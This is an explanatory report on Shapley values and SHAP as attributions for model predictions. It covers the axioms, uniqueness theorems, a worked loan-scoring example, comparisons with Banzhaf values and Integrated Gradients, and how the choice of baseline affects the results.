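# Shapley values as explanations of machine-learning predictions: the idea behind SHAP, its computation and its interpretation

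## What is a Shapley value, and how does it explain a prediction?

A Shapley value is one player's share of a payoff that several players obtain together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule for calculating it in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. Economists use it to divide revenue, and political scientists use it to measure voting power. Machine-learning researchers use it to explain a trained model's output. They treat the input features as the players and a single prediction as the payoff, and the rule gives each feature a number, called its attribution, as its share of that prediction. The best-known version is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

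### The problem of a single prediction

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so anyone can see how much each feature contributed to the total. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) contrast this case with the most widely used models, such as deep neural networks and tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. These models perform so many operations on their inputs that nobody can find the role of one feature by looking at the parameters.

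People still have reasons to ask about that role. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, name several: an applicant whom a bank has refused may want to find a mistake in the file, or to learn what would have to change, and an oversight agency may want to know whether race or gender influenced the decision. (Whether Shapley values are good at meeting any of these needs is a separate matter.)

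The obvious approach is to change one feature and watch how far the output moves. A small example shows where this goes wrong. Suppose a lender scores applicants by the formula

$$f = 20 + 30a + 10b + 20ab$$

where $a$ is 1 for a high income and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is 1 for a clean repayment record and 0 otherwise. The lender's file also holds a third feature, $c$, which is 1 for certain postcodes, but $c$ has no term in the formula. The applicant has the values (1,1,1) and scores 80. For comparison, take an applicant with the values (0,0,0), who scores 20. This comparison case is the baseline, and an explanation of the score has to account for the 60 points between the two.

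Removing only the high income lowers the score from 80 to 30, a loss of 50. Removing only the clean record lowers it from 80 to 50, a loss of 30. These losses total 80 points, 20 more than the 60-point difference between the prediction and the baseline. Adding each feature separately to the baseline gives gains of 30 and 10, which total 20 points too few. Both totals are wrong because of the interaction term $20ab$, which adds 20 points only when both features are present. The first method counts those points twice, and the second omits them.

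The one-at-a-time method can fail completely on other models. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives the example of the logical expression "1 OR 1". If either value is hidden, the result is still certainly 1, so the method wrongly concludes that neither value matters. Datta and colleagues found the same problem in a classifier they trained on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They replaced single features with random values for 19,537 people, and for more than half of them, no feature had any influence on the outcome when changed alone. A usable method has to consider features in combination and then convert the results into one number per feature.

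### Games and marginal contributions

Game theorists had already solved a problem of this form. A coalitional game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that assigns each subset $S$ of the players a number $v(S)$, the payoff that subset obtains. Game theorists call the subsets coalitions and $v$ the characteristic function, while machine-learning researchers usually call $v$ the value function. There are $2^n$ subsets, including the empty set and $N$ itself.

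Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, illustrates the idea with a market where each trader owns either one right glove or one left glove. A pair sells for one dollar and an odd glove is worthless, so a coalition's payoff in dollars is the number of pairs it can make. If there are two right-glove owners and one left-glove owner, the left-glove owner adds one dollar to a coalition that already includes at least one of the others, and nothing to an empty coalition. The change in payoff when player $i$ joins a coalition $S$, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, is the player's marginal contribution to $S$, and it usually differs from one coalition to the next.

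Shapley's answer was to average each player's contribution over all the orders in which the players could arrive one by one, with every order equally likely. In each order, a player's credit is the change in payoff when that player arrives. The Shapley value is the expected credit, or in Shapley's words the player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The left-glove owner arrives first in a third of the orders and adds nothing, but adds a dollar in the rest, so the owner's Shapley value is two thirds of a dollar. Each right-glove owner gets a sixth of a dollar as credit for the pairs they could form, even though pure competition would drive the price of the oversupplied right gloves to zero.

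### The formula in two forms

Written out, the average over orders is

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right]$$

Here $\phi_i(v)$ is the Shapley value of player $i$ in the game $v$. The sum runs over all orders $\pi$ of the players, of which there are $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in $\pi$. The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ when it joins those players.

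Many orders produce the same bracket, because only the membership of the set before $i$ matters and its internal arrangement does not. If that set is $S$, with $|S|$ members, its members can line up in $|S|!$ ways, and the $n - |S| - 1$ players who come after $i$ can line up in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. Collecting equal terms turns the average over orders into a weighted sum over subsets:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} p(S)\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr), \qquad p(S) = \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$$

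The sum now runs over every subset $S$ of $N \setminus \{i\}$, the set of all players except $i$. The weight $p(S)$ is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$ in a random order, and these probabilities add up to 1. Datta and colleagues describe the same weights as a two-step draw that first picks a size from 0 to $n-1$ and then a coalition of that size, with equal chances at each step. Very small and very large coalitions each get more weight than medium-sized ones because fewer coalitions share the weight of their size. With ten players, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/10, while each coalition of four has a weight of 1/1,260.

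Both forms contain only differences of $v$, so adding a constant to every payoff does not change the Shapley values. In any single order, the credits add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the payoff of all the players together and the payoff of the empty set, so the averages add up to the same amount. Theorists call this property efficiency, and it is one of the axioms from which Shapley derived the rule.

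### The loan score worked through

To apply the rule to the loan score, we treat the three features as the players. The payoff for each subset is the score when the features in the subset have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline's values. Three features form eight subsets, including the empty one, so there are eight payoffs.

| Features present ($S$) | Input $(a,b,c)$ | $v(S)$ |
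|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0) | 20 |
| a | (1,0,0) | 50 |
| b | (0,1,0) | 30 |
| c | (0,0,1) | 20 |
| a, b | (1,1,0) | 80 |
| a, c | (1,0,1) | 50 |
| b, c | (0,1,1) | 30 |
| a, b, c | (1,1,1) | 80 |

Three features can be added in six orders. In the order a, b, c, for instance, adding income (a) raises the score from 20 to 50, adding the repayment record (b) raises it to 80, and adding the postcode (c) leaves it at 80.

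| Order of arrival | Credit to a | Credit to b | Credit to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| **Average** | **40** | **20** | **0** |

High income receives 40 points, the clean record 20 and the postcode 0. These add up to 60, the difference to be explained (80 − 20).

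The subset formula gives the same result. Four subsets do not contain $a$: the empty set, {b}, {c} and {b, c}. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the marginal contributions of $a$ to them are 30, 50, 30 and 50. The weighted sum is 10 + 8⅓ + 5 + 16⅔ = 40.

The 40 can also be worked out more quickly. Income adds 30 points by itself and the clean record adds 10 by itself. The 20 points of the interaction need both, and the rule gives 10 to each, which brings income to 40. Štrumbelj and Kononenko built their method this way. They first separated the prediction into the contributions of every subset of feature values, then divided each subset's contribution equally among its members, reasoning that the interaction would not exist if any one of them were missing. They proved afterwards that the result is the Shapley value.

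Their approach also fixes the "1 OR 1" case. With both values hidden and all combinations equally likely, the chance of a result of 1 is 3/4. Revealing either value raises that chance by 1/4, to 1, and revealing the second adds nothing. Because the two values are redundant, the pair has an interaction of −1/4. Splitting this equally takes 1/8 from each value's individual 1/4, so each contributes 1/8, whereas the one-at-a-time method gave each zero.

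The 40 points attributed to income are an average over two cases, adding income before the clean record and adding it after, so no single change to the applicant's file moves the score by 40. If an applicant at the baseline gained a high income, the score would rise by 30. If the actual applicant lost the high income and kept everything else, the score would drop by 50.

### A model is not yet a game

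The formula for the score in the example requires numbers for both $a$ and $b$, so it has no output for an applicant whose repayment record is absent. The analyst chose to fill in the baseline's zeros. Chen and colleagues stress that machine-learning models are not coalitional games until someone defines a game from them, and Lundberg and Lee note that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs.

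Shapley's theory takes the payoffs as given, so it offers no guidance here. That is reasonable for a firm, which could in principle send half its workers home and measure what the rest produce. For the loan score, the formula and the applicant's data determine only two of the eight payoffs. The payoff is 80 for the full set and also for {a, b}, which lacks only the postcode, a feature the formula ignores. The other six payoffs depend on what the analyst substitutes for an absent income or repayment record, such as a single baseline value or an average over many cases. The example uses a single baseline, and Chen and colleagues call the resulting numbers baseline Shapley values.

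The analyst also chooses the payoff. This report's example divides a single score, but Chen and colleagues point out that an analyst can also divide the model's error, on one case or on a whole dataset. Datta and colleagues let the payoff be any "quantity of interest", including the gap between two groups in their rates of favourable decisions. The formula stays the same, but the meaning of the resulting Shapley values depends on which payoff is divided.

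### From 1953 to SHAP

Shapley originally wanted to determine in advance what a game is worth to a person who may have to play it. He derived this value from three axioms in *A value for n-person games*. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as a central solution concept of cooperative game theory, with applications to economic and political models.

The next application was in statistics. Analysts who fit a regression often want to know how important each predictor is. This is hard to say when predictors are correlated, because the improvement from adding one depends on which others are already in the model. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, applied the Shapley value to this problem. They treated the predictors as players and the regression's $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that it accounts for, as the payoff. Other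 statisticians had reached the same division earlier without noticing that it was Shapley's. Lundberg and Lee count Lipovetsky and Conklin's work among the forerunners of SHAP and present it as a way of comparing predictions for one input. That is a little misleading, because Lipovetsky and Conklin divided the fit of a whole regression.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko extended Shapley values to single predictions. In 2009, they retrained the classifier on every subset of features and compared the outputs. Their 2010 method keeps the original classifier and averages its output over possible values of the absent features. It estimates the Shapley values from random samples of feature orders, which avoids going through all $2^n$ subsets. They tested it on eight kinds of classifier, from decision trees to neural networks. Datta, Sen and Zick arrived at a similar sampling method in 2016, motivated by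 a concern with accountability and discrimination.

Lundberg and Lee's contribution was largely one of unification. In a precursor, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), they wrote of "expectation Shapley values"; the name SHAP followed a year later. They observed that six existing methods, three of them with no apparent link to game theory, all explain a prediction by a sum of the same form:

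$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 z_1 + \dots + \phi_M z_M$$

Each $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if absent, $M$ is the number of features, $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, and $\phi_0$ is the output with no feature present. Lundberg and Lee argued that, once the analyst has decided how to treat absent features, only the Shapley values satisfy a few desirable properties.

For the loan applicant, the sum is $g = 20 + 40z_a + 20z_b + 0z_c$. It equals the real score when every feature is present (80) and when none is (20), but it can differ when only some are present. With income alone, $g$ is 60, while the lender's formula gives 50. A sum of separate effects cannot represent an interaction, so the income term includes half of the 20 joint points even when the clean record is missing.

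### Three things with similar names

"Shapley value" and "SHAP value" mean different things, although writers often use them interchangeably. The Shapley value is a rule from 1953 that gives exactly one set of numbers for any coalitional game. SHAP is a 2017 framework that applies this rule to a particular kind of game. In Lundberg and Lee's definition, $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$. That expectation is hard to compute, so they also propose simpler approximations, including one that treats the features as independent. As Chen and colleagues recount, this led to several kinds of Shapley explanation, which can give different results for the same prediction.

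The third is `shap`, in lower case, the software package that Lundberg and Lee released with their paper. Chen and colleagues call it the most famous package of its kind. To interpret a "SHAP value" of 40 in a report, a reader therefore needs to know which game the analyst set up and whether the software computed the value exactly or estimated it. For the loan score, the game uses the baseline (0,0,0), and the calculation is exact, covering all eight subsets.

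## Why divide a prediction by Shapley's rule rather than another?

Shapley's rule credits the loan applicant's income with 40 of the 60 points and the clean record with 20, because it splits the 20 joint points equally. An analyst could divide the 60 points differently, such as by crediting the features in one fixed order or by giving each feature the same amount. The usual argument for Shapley's rule is that it is provably the only rule that meets a few conditions, called axioms, that a division should meet in every game.

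### The four axioms

The first axiom, efficiency, requires the shares to add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) see this as part of the task, which is to divide the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline.

Symmetry requires that two players get equal shares if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them. Two features that meet this condition therefore get the same attribution, whatever their names or positions in the data file. The null-player axiom requires that a player whose marginal contribution is always zero, such as the postcode in the loan score, get a share of zero.

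Additivity requires that if two games $v$ and $w$ have the same players, each player's share in the combined game $v + w$ must equal the sum of that player's shares in $v$ and in $w$. This is convenient for models that are sums. A gradient-boosted model, for instance, adds up the outputs of many decision trees, so an analyst can explain each tree separately and add up the attributions.

Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, count only three axioms because they build efficiency into the definition of a value. They show that if any one of the three is dropped, a rule other than Shapley's can satisfy the remaining two. The table shows the results of applying their three alternative rules to the loan score. It also includes the method of removing one feature at a time, which fails efficiency.

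| Rule | Income | Clean record | Postcode | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 40 | 20 | 0 | none |
| Use only orders that start with the clean record | 50 | 10 | 0 | symmetry |
| Equal shares for all features | 20 | 20 | 20 | null player |
| Equal shares for the features that have an effect | 30 | 30 | 0 | additivity |
| Loss from removing each feature alone | 50 | 30 | 0 | efficiency |

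### Why only one rule meets all four

Shapley's proof breaks a game into simpler games whose payoffs are easy to divide. For any non-empty set of players $T$, the unanimity game $u_T$ has a payoff of 1 for every coalition that includes all of $T$ and 0 for every other. Players outside $T$ never change the payoff, so by the null-player axiom they get nothing. Players inside $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares. By efficiency these shares add up to 1, so each member of $T$ gets $1/|T|$, or $c/|T|$ if the payoff is $c$ instead of 1.

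Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, and there is only one way to write it:

$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq S} c_T$$

To find the weights $c_T$, start with the smallest coalitions and work upwards, subtracting from each payoff whatever the smaller coalitions inside it already account for. In the loan score, the empty set has a payoff of 20. Income alone raises this to 50, so its weight is 30, and the clean record alone raises it to 30, so its weight is 10. The two together reach 80, and 80 − 20 − 30 − 10 leaves a weight of 20 for the pair. All the weights that involve the postcode are zero, which gives

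$$v = 20 + 30u_{\{a\}} + 10u_{\{b\}} + 20u_{\{a,b\}}$$

The first three axioms determine how each piece is divided. Income gets 30 points, the clean record gets 10, and the two split the pair's 20 points equally. Additivity then requires each feature's share in the whole game to be the sum of its shares in the pieces, which gives 40, 20 and 0. The same steps work for any game, so at most one rule can satisfy all four axioms. The Shapley value, which is the average over orders, satisfies them, so it is the only rule that does.

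Shapley's rule splits the 20 joint points equally, even though income on its own is worth three times as much as the clean record. Dividing them in that proportion, 15 to 5, would give totals of 45 and 15. This division is also efficient, treats equal features equally and gives the postcode nothing, but it violates additivity, under which the division of the joint piece cannot depend on what the features contribute in the other pieces.

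### Lundberg and Lee's theorem

Lundberg and Lee derived the Shapley value from a different list of three properties, which leaves out additivity. The properties apply to an explanation $g$ that has the additive form described earlier.

Local accuracy requires $g$ to equal the model's output at the explained input, which is efficiency under another name.

Missingness requires that any feature absent from the input being explained receive an attribution of zero. It is easy to confuse with the null-player axiom, which concerns features that are present but make no difference. Missingness has no effect for an applicant whose file is complete.

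Consistency compares two models. Let $v$ and $v'$ be the games that they produce for the same input. If

$$v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v'(S) \geq v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

for every coalition $S$ without $i$, then the attribution of $i$ must be at least as large for the second model as for the first. Suppose the lender raises the coefficient of income from 30 to 50. The clean record still adds 10 points without income and 30 with it, so the inequality holds in both directions and the record's attribution has to stay the same. Equal sharing among the features with an effect fails this test. The total to be divided rises from 60 to 80, and the record's share goes up from 30 to 40 because of a change that concerns only income.

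Lundberg and Lee state in their Theorem 1 that only one explanation of this form has all three properties, the one whose attributions are the Shapley values. They concluded that any other method of this form must violate local accuracy or consistency. One method they criticized was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a complex model's outputs near one input, using weights that its users choose by rule of thumb.

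The theorem adapts a result that Young circulated in a 1982 working paper, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, and published in a journal in 1985. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that is efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic. Strong monotonicity is the same requirement as consistency. His proof assumes neither additivity nor the null-player axiom. It relies on the fact that a player with identical marginal contributions in two games must get the same share in both.

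For the loan score, the argument starts with only the joint piece, $20u_{\{a,b\}}$. The postcode contributes nothing to any coalition, just as in a game where every payoff is zero. Symmetry and efficiency give every player zero in that game, so the postcode also gets zero here, and income and the clean record get 10 each. Adding $30u_{\{a\}}$ doesn't change the clean record's marginal contributions, so it keeps its 10, and income gets the other 40 of the 50 points. Adding $10u_{\{b\}}$ then doesn't change income's marginal contributions, so income keeps its 40 and the clean record gets the remaining 20. Young's general proof uses induction on the number of such pieces.

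In their version of the theorem, Lundberg and Lee mistakenly claimed that symmetry, which Young had assumed, was redundant in their setting. Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with the model $x_1x_2x_3$, for an input where all three features are 1 and a dataset where each is almost always 0. If an analyst always adds the features in the order 1, 2, 3 and credits each with the change it makes, the third feature gets almost all the credit. This method has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties, but its credits differ from the Shapley values, which are about 1/3 each. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, also gives a counterexample and proves the theorem with symmetry restored as a fourth property.

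The repair has little downside if one wants equal features to be treated equally anyway, but not everyone does. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a proposal to deliberately give up symmetry and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects.

### One division per game, many games per model

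Both versions of the theorem take the payoffs as given. Suppose the analyst instead compares the loan applicant with someone who has a low income but a clean record, with the values (0,1,0) and a score of 30. The difference to explain is now 50 points. The applicant also has a clean record, so that feature never changes the score. The attributions are 50 for income and 0 for the other two features, compared with 40, 20 and 0 under the original baseline. Both sets of numbers are Shapley values and satisfy every axiom.

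The theorem excludes the other four rules in the table once the payoffs are fixed. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore go too far when they write that methods that define the payoffs differently can give such different results that they end up "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". But the theorem cannot justify the choice of payoffs, so it cannot show that a given set of SHAP values is the only reasonable explanation of a prediction.

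The axioms apply to the game $v$, which is a different function from the model $f$, so with some value functions a feature that the model ignores is not a null player. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore state their conditions in terms of the model. They prove that baseline Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy versions of the four axioms and two further conditions. The first is that changing a feature's units does not change the attributions. The second, demand monotonicity, is that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature must never lower its attribution.

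Even this does not leave a single method. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, only Integrated Gradients qualifies, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the explained input. When a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, proportionality requires attributions in proportion to the feature values. The model $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ outputs 216 for inputs 5 and 1. Baseline Shapley values divide this into 170 and 46, and Integrated Gradients into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. Neither set of conditions is obviously better. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which of two such methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

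### The dispute over additivity

Additivity has had critics for decades. Osborne and Rubinstein describe it as "mathematically convenient but hard to motivate", because people may behave in a combined game in ways unrelated to how they behave in either game alone. They also cite Luce and Raiffa, who in 1957 saw the axiom as "a flaw in the concept of value". Kumar and colleagues quote Osborne and Rubinstein and apply the objection to machine learning. In their view, the sum of two games has no special meaning, and imposing additivity limits the kinds of model that Shapley values can explain intuitively.

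The objection about behaviour is weaker for features, because they do not bargain or change their strategy. Dividing a prediction is closer to sharing a cost. Osborne and Rubinstein find additivity somewhat more attractive in cost sharing, where it requires the charge for two services to be the sum of the charges for each. More directly, Sundararajan and Najmi argue that an attribution imposes a linear form on a function, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the function already has.

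Kumar and colleagues themselves show what can happen without additivity, using a linear model, $f = \beta_0 + \beta_1x_1 + \dots + \beta_dx_d$, with independent features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - E[X_i])$, its coefficient times its distance from the average. Their alternative rule gives nothing to the null players and divides the total equally among the other features, so it satisfies every axiom except additivity. For a lender's score of $20 + 50a + 10b$, it would give income and the clean record 30 points each, although their coefficients are 50 and 10.

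This reply depends on how one defines the players who stand apart from the equal split. Osborne and Rubinstein use a broader term, the dummy player, for anyone who adds the same amount to every coalition, and they require that player's share to be exactly that amount. Every feature of a linear model is a dummy in this sense, so the axiom gives 50 and 10 without any help from additivity. The problem returns with the smallest interaction. If the score is $20 + 50a + 10b + ab$, neither feature is a dummy any longer, and the equal split gives each of them 30.5 points. One joint point has then moved the clean record from 10 to 30.5, whereas its Shapley value moves only from 10 to 10.5. (Kumar and colleagues add that for some models that multiply their features, the Shapley value itself gives equal and uninformative shares.)

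By Young's theorem, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and consistency. Since the Shapley value is additive, anyone who rejects additivity must reject at least one of these three conditions. The proportional split of the joint points, for example, also breaks consistency. If the coefficient of income rises from 30 to 50, the clean record's attribution falls from 15 to about 13.3, although its marginal contributions do not change.

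Osborne and Rubinstein present another derivation that doesn't use additivity. It relies on a condition they call balanced contributions, which requires that, for any two players, the amount the first gains from the second's participation equal the amount the second gains from the first's. In our example, income gets 30 points if the clean record is not a player and stays at its baseline value, and the clean record gets 10 if income is not a player. The condition therefore requires $\phi_a - 30 = \phi_b - 10$. Since the two shares add up to 60, income must get 40 and the clean record 20. Several independent sets of premises thus lead to Shapley's rule, which strengthens the case for it, although all of them include efficiency.

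### What changes without efficiency

Efficiency is itself open to doubt. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), which deals with importance across a whole dataset, objects that a fixed total may distort the results when variables are correlated or interact in non-linear ways. The best-known alternative without a fixed total is the Banzhaf value, which political scientists use to measure voting power. It averages a player's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition:

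$$\beta_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

The Banzhaf value is the average effect of adding a feature when a separate coin toss decides whether each other feature is present. It satisfies symmetry, additivity and the null-player axiom. For the loan score it gives 40, 20 and 0, the same as the Shapley value, because the two rules differ only when an interaction involves three or more features.

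The model $x_1x_2x_3$, with all features at 1 and a baseline of zeros, is the simplest case where Shapley and Banzhaf values differ. Each feature can join four coalitions of the other two, including the empty one, and it raises the output from 0 to 1 only when both are already present. Its Banzhaf value, the average of its contributions to the four coalitions, is therefore 1/4, while its Shapley value is 1/3. The three Banzhaf values add up to 3/4, so a quarter of the prediction is not assigned to any feature. For a product of ten features, each Banzhaf value is 1/512, and together they account for about 2% of the output.

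The total can also be too large. If the output is 1 when at least two of three features are present and 0 otherwise, adding a feature changes the output for two of the four coalitions of the other features. Each Banzhaf value is therefore 1/2, and the total is 3/2 instead of 1. An analyst could rescale the values in each game to match the prediction, but the scaling factor would vary from game to game, so the rule would no longer be additive.

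The two rules can also rank the features differently, which matters to a user who only wants a ranking and might not care about the total. In the model $x_1x_2x_3 + 0.3x_4$, again with ones for the input and zeros for the baseline, the fourth feature gets 0.3 under both rules. Shapley's rule gives each of the first three about 0.33, which puts the fourth feature last, while Banzhaf's gives each of them 0.25, which puts it first.

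## What replaces an absent feature, and which baseline should be used?

The simplest way to fill in an absent income or repayment record is to use another applicant's value, or the values of many other applicants in turn.

### One baseline or many

Let $x$ be the explained input and $x'$ the baseline. Baseline Shapley values are the Shapley values of the game

$$v_{x'}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}})$$

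where $x_S$ stands for the explained input's values for the features in $S$, and $x'_{\bar{S}}$ for the baseline's values for all the other features. Each payoff takes a single run of the model.

Marginal Shapley values use a set of baselines $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(m)}$, called the background dataset, and average the model's output over them:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} f(x_S, x^{(j)}_{\bar{S}})$$

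The word "marginal" here refers to the marginal distribution of the absent features, which is their distribution ignoring the values of the features in $S$. Conditional Shapley values take those values into account. This sense of "marginal" is unrelated to marginal contributions, which every kind of Shapley value uses. Some writers call marginal values "interventional" because of a causal argument for them.

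The second game is the average of $m$ games of the first kind. By additivity, its Shapley values must then be the averages of the baseline Shapley values. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove this for any distribution of baselines. In the loan example, income and repayment record can combine in four ways, which gives four possible baselines for the applicant who scored 80:

| Baseline $(a,b)$ | Baseline score | Difference to explain | Income | Clean record |
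|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 20 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| (0,1) | 30 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 50 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| (1,1) | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **45** | **35** | **22.5** | **12.5** |

If the four are equally common in the background dataset, the marginal Shapley values are 22.5 for income and 12.5 for the clean record. The averaged game gives the same result, with payoffs of 45 for the empty set, 65 for income, 55 for the clean record and 80 for both. Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, an average of 22.5. The postcode gets zero against every baseline, so its average is zero.

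For a linear model, using the average applicant as a single baseline gives the same attributions as using each applicant as a baseline and averaging the results. It may be quicker, but Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, point out that it is wrong for non-linear models. Suppose half the lender's applicants are (0,0) and the other half (1,1). Averaging the attributions from the table gives 20 for income and 10 for the clean record, while using the average applicant, (0.5, 0.5), as the baseline gives 22.5 and 12.5. Datta and colleagues' method, which draws each absent feature separately, also gives 22.5 and 12.5, because it mixes incomes and records into combinations that no applicant has.

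### The search for a neutral baseline

Analysts often look for a neutral baseline, one that carries no information, so that the attributions seem to describe the explained input alone. Zero is a common choice, but its meaning depends on how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. One version codes men as 0 and adds 10 for women. The other codes men as 1, starts 10 higher and subtracts 10 for men, so it makes the same predictions. With an all-zero baseline, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 in the first version, where the baseline represents a man, and −10 in the second, where it represents a woman.

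Sundararajan and Najmi require that changing a feature's units not change its attribution. This condition assumes that the analyst converts the baseline along with the feature, so a baseline of 0 °C becomes 32 °F. An analyst who enters 0 on both scales has chosen two different temperatures, so the attributions can differ without violating the condition.

A mean baseline avoids the coding problem. In the same example, it gives gender the same attribution under both codings, and gives height and weight zero because the man is average in both. However, the mean of the gender column represents someone half male and half female, and no such person appears in the data. This problem is worse for a feature with many unordered categories, such as postcode.

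Knowledge of the subject sometimes rules out a baseline. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) deals with neural networks that predict physical processes, such as the flow of water through rock. Zero is not a valid value for some inputs, including permeability and density, so the paper recommends a mean baseline for them. When an input's mean is close to zero, the zero and mean baselines are almost the same. The paper generally advises choosing the baseline case by case.

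Images have a different problem. A pixel with the same value in the explained image and the baseline gets zero attribution, however much it matters to the picture, because replacing it changes nothing. Chen, Lundberg and Lee tested this on a network that classifies small photographs with about 76% accuracy. With an all-black baseline image, the black parts of a photograph received very little credit, even where they seemed important. When the researchers averaged over 1,000 random training images instead, dark pixels received a large share. They call the first result biased. That is a little harsh, because black pixels cannot explain how a photograph differs from a black image, but hardly anyone wants that difference explained. Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or mean image, although a mean image also gives too little credit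 to regions that resemble it, to a lesser degree.

Could one define neutrality precisely and then look for a value that fits? Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, attempts this for text. One of the examples is the film review "plot is fun but confusing", which a language model classifies as negative. Lu's reference ranking, chosen by testing several rankings that researchers had suggested, puts "plot" second only to "confusing" as a reason for the classification. But suppose both words are absent and the method fills the gaps with words that suit the sentence. For "practice is fun but brief", the model's probability of a negative review is 0.51. Restoring "plot" lowers it to 0.03, so in this comparison "plot" counts heavily against the classification it is supposed to support. Lu blames the substitute, because "practice" itself pushes the model towards a negative verdict.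 The proposed remedy is to prefer a substitute $x_i'$ that is uninformative about the label $y$:

$$p(y \mid x_i') = p(y)$$

This criterion is clear, but Lu notes that it is necessary and not sufficient. A word may be uninformative by itself and still affect the prediction in combination with others. In tabular data, a feature may also have no value that meets the criterion. If the four kinds of loan applicant are equally common, the average score is 45, but it is 25 among applicants with a low income and 65 among those with a high income, so neither value of income is neutral. The same is true of any yes-or-no feature whose two groups have different average scores.

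### Attributions as comparisons

If no baseline is neutral, an analyst can choose one deliberately and present the attributions as a comparison, as Merrick and Taly recommend. They interpret baseline Shapley values as explaining why a model produced one output rather than another. Like Kumar and colleagues, they connect this idea to research in psychology and the social sciences suggesting that people usually explain a surprising event by contrasting it with something that did not happen. For the loan applicant, the attributions of 40 and 20 explain why the score was 80 rather than 20, and those of 50 and 0 explain why it was 80 rather than 30.

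With a background dataset, the baseline is the average prediction. Kumar and colleagues object that this average may not match any real case, so nobody who understands the situation would have expected it. In the loan example, the average is 45, a score that no applicant can get. The averaging theorem partly answers this objection, because it lets us read the attributions as a summary of many comparisons with real applicants, but we still have to choose which applicants to include.

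Merrick and Taly trained a model on records from Lending Club, an American lender, to predict the probability that a borrower will default. They assumed a cut-off that accepts 15% of applications. A borrower with a high income had a predicted risk of 0.28 and would have been refused. They explained this prediction twice, first against all applicants and then against accepted applicants only. A positive number means that the feature raised the predicted risk.

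| | All applicants | Accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The number of recently opened accounts ranks first in both columns. The borrower's debts, credit score and income seem irrelevant in the first column, but in the second they account for 0.07 of a difference of about 0.23. With this cut-off, 85% of all applicants are refused, so the first column compares the borrower mostly with other refused applicants. Someone who asks why they were refused probably wants the second column.

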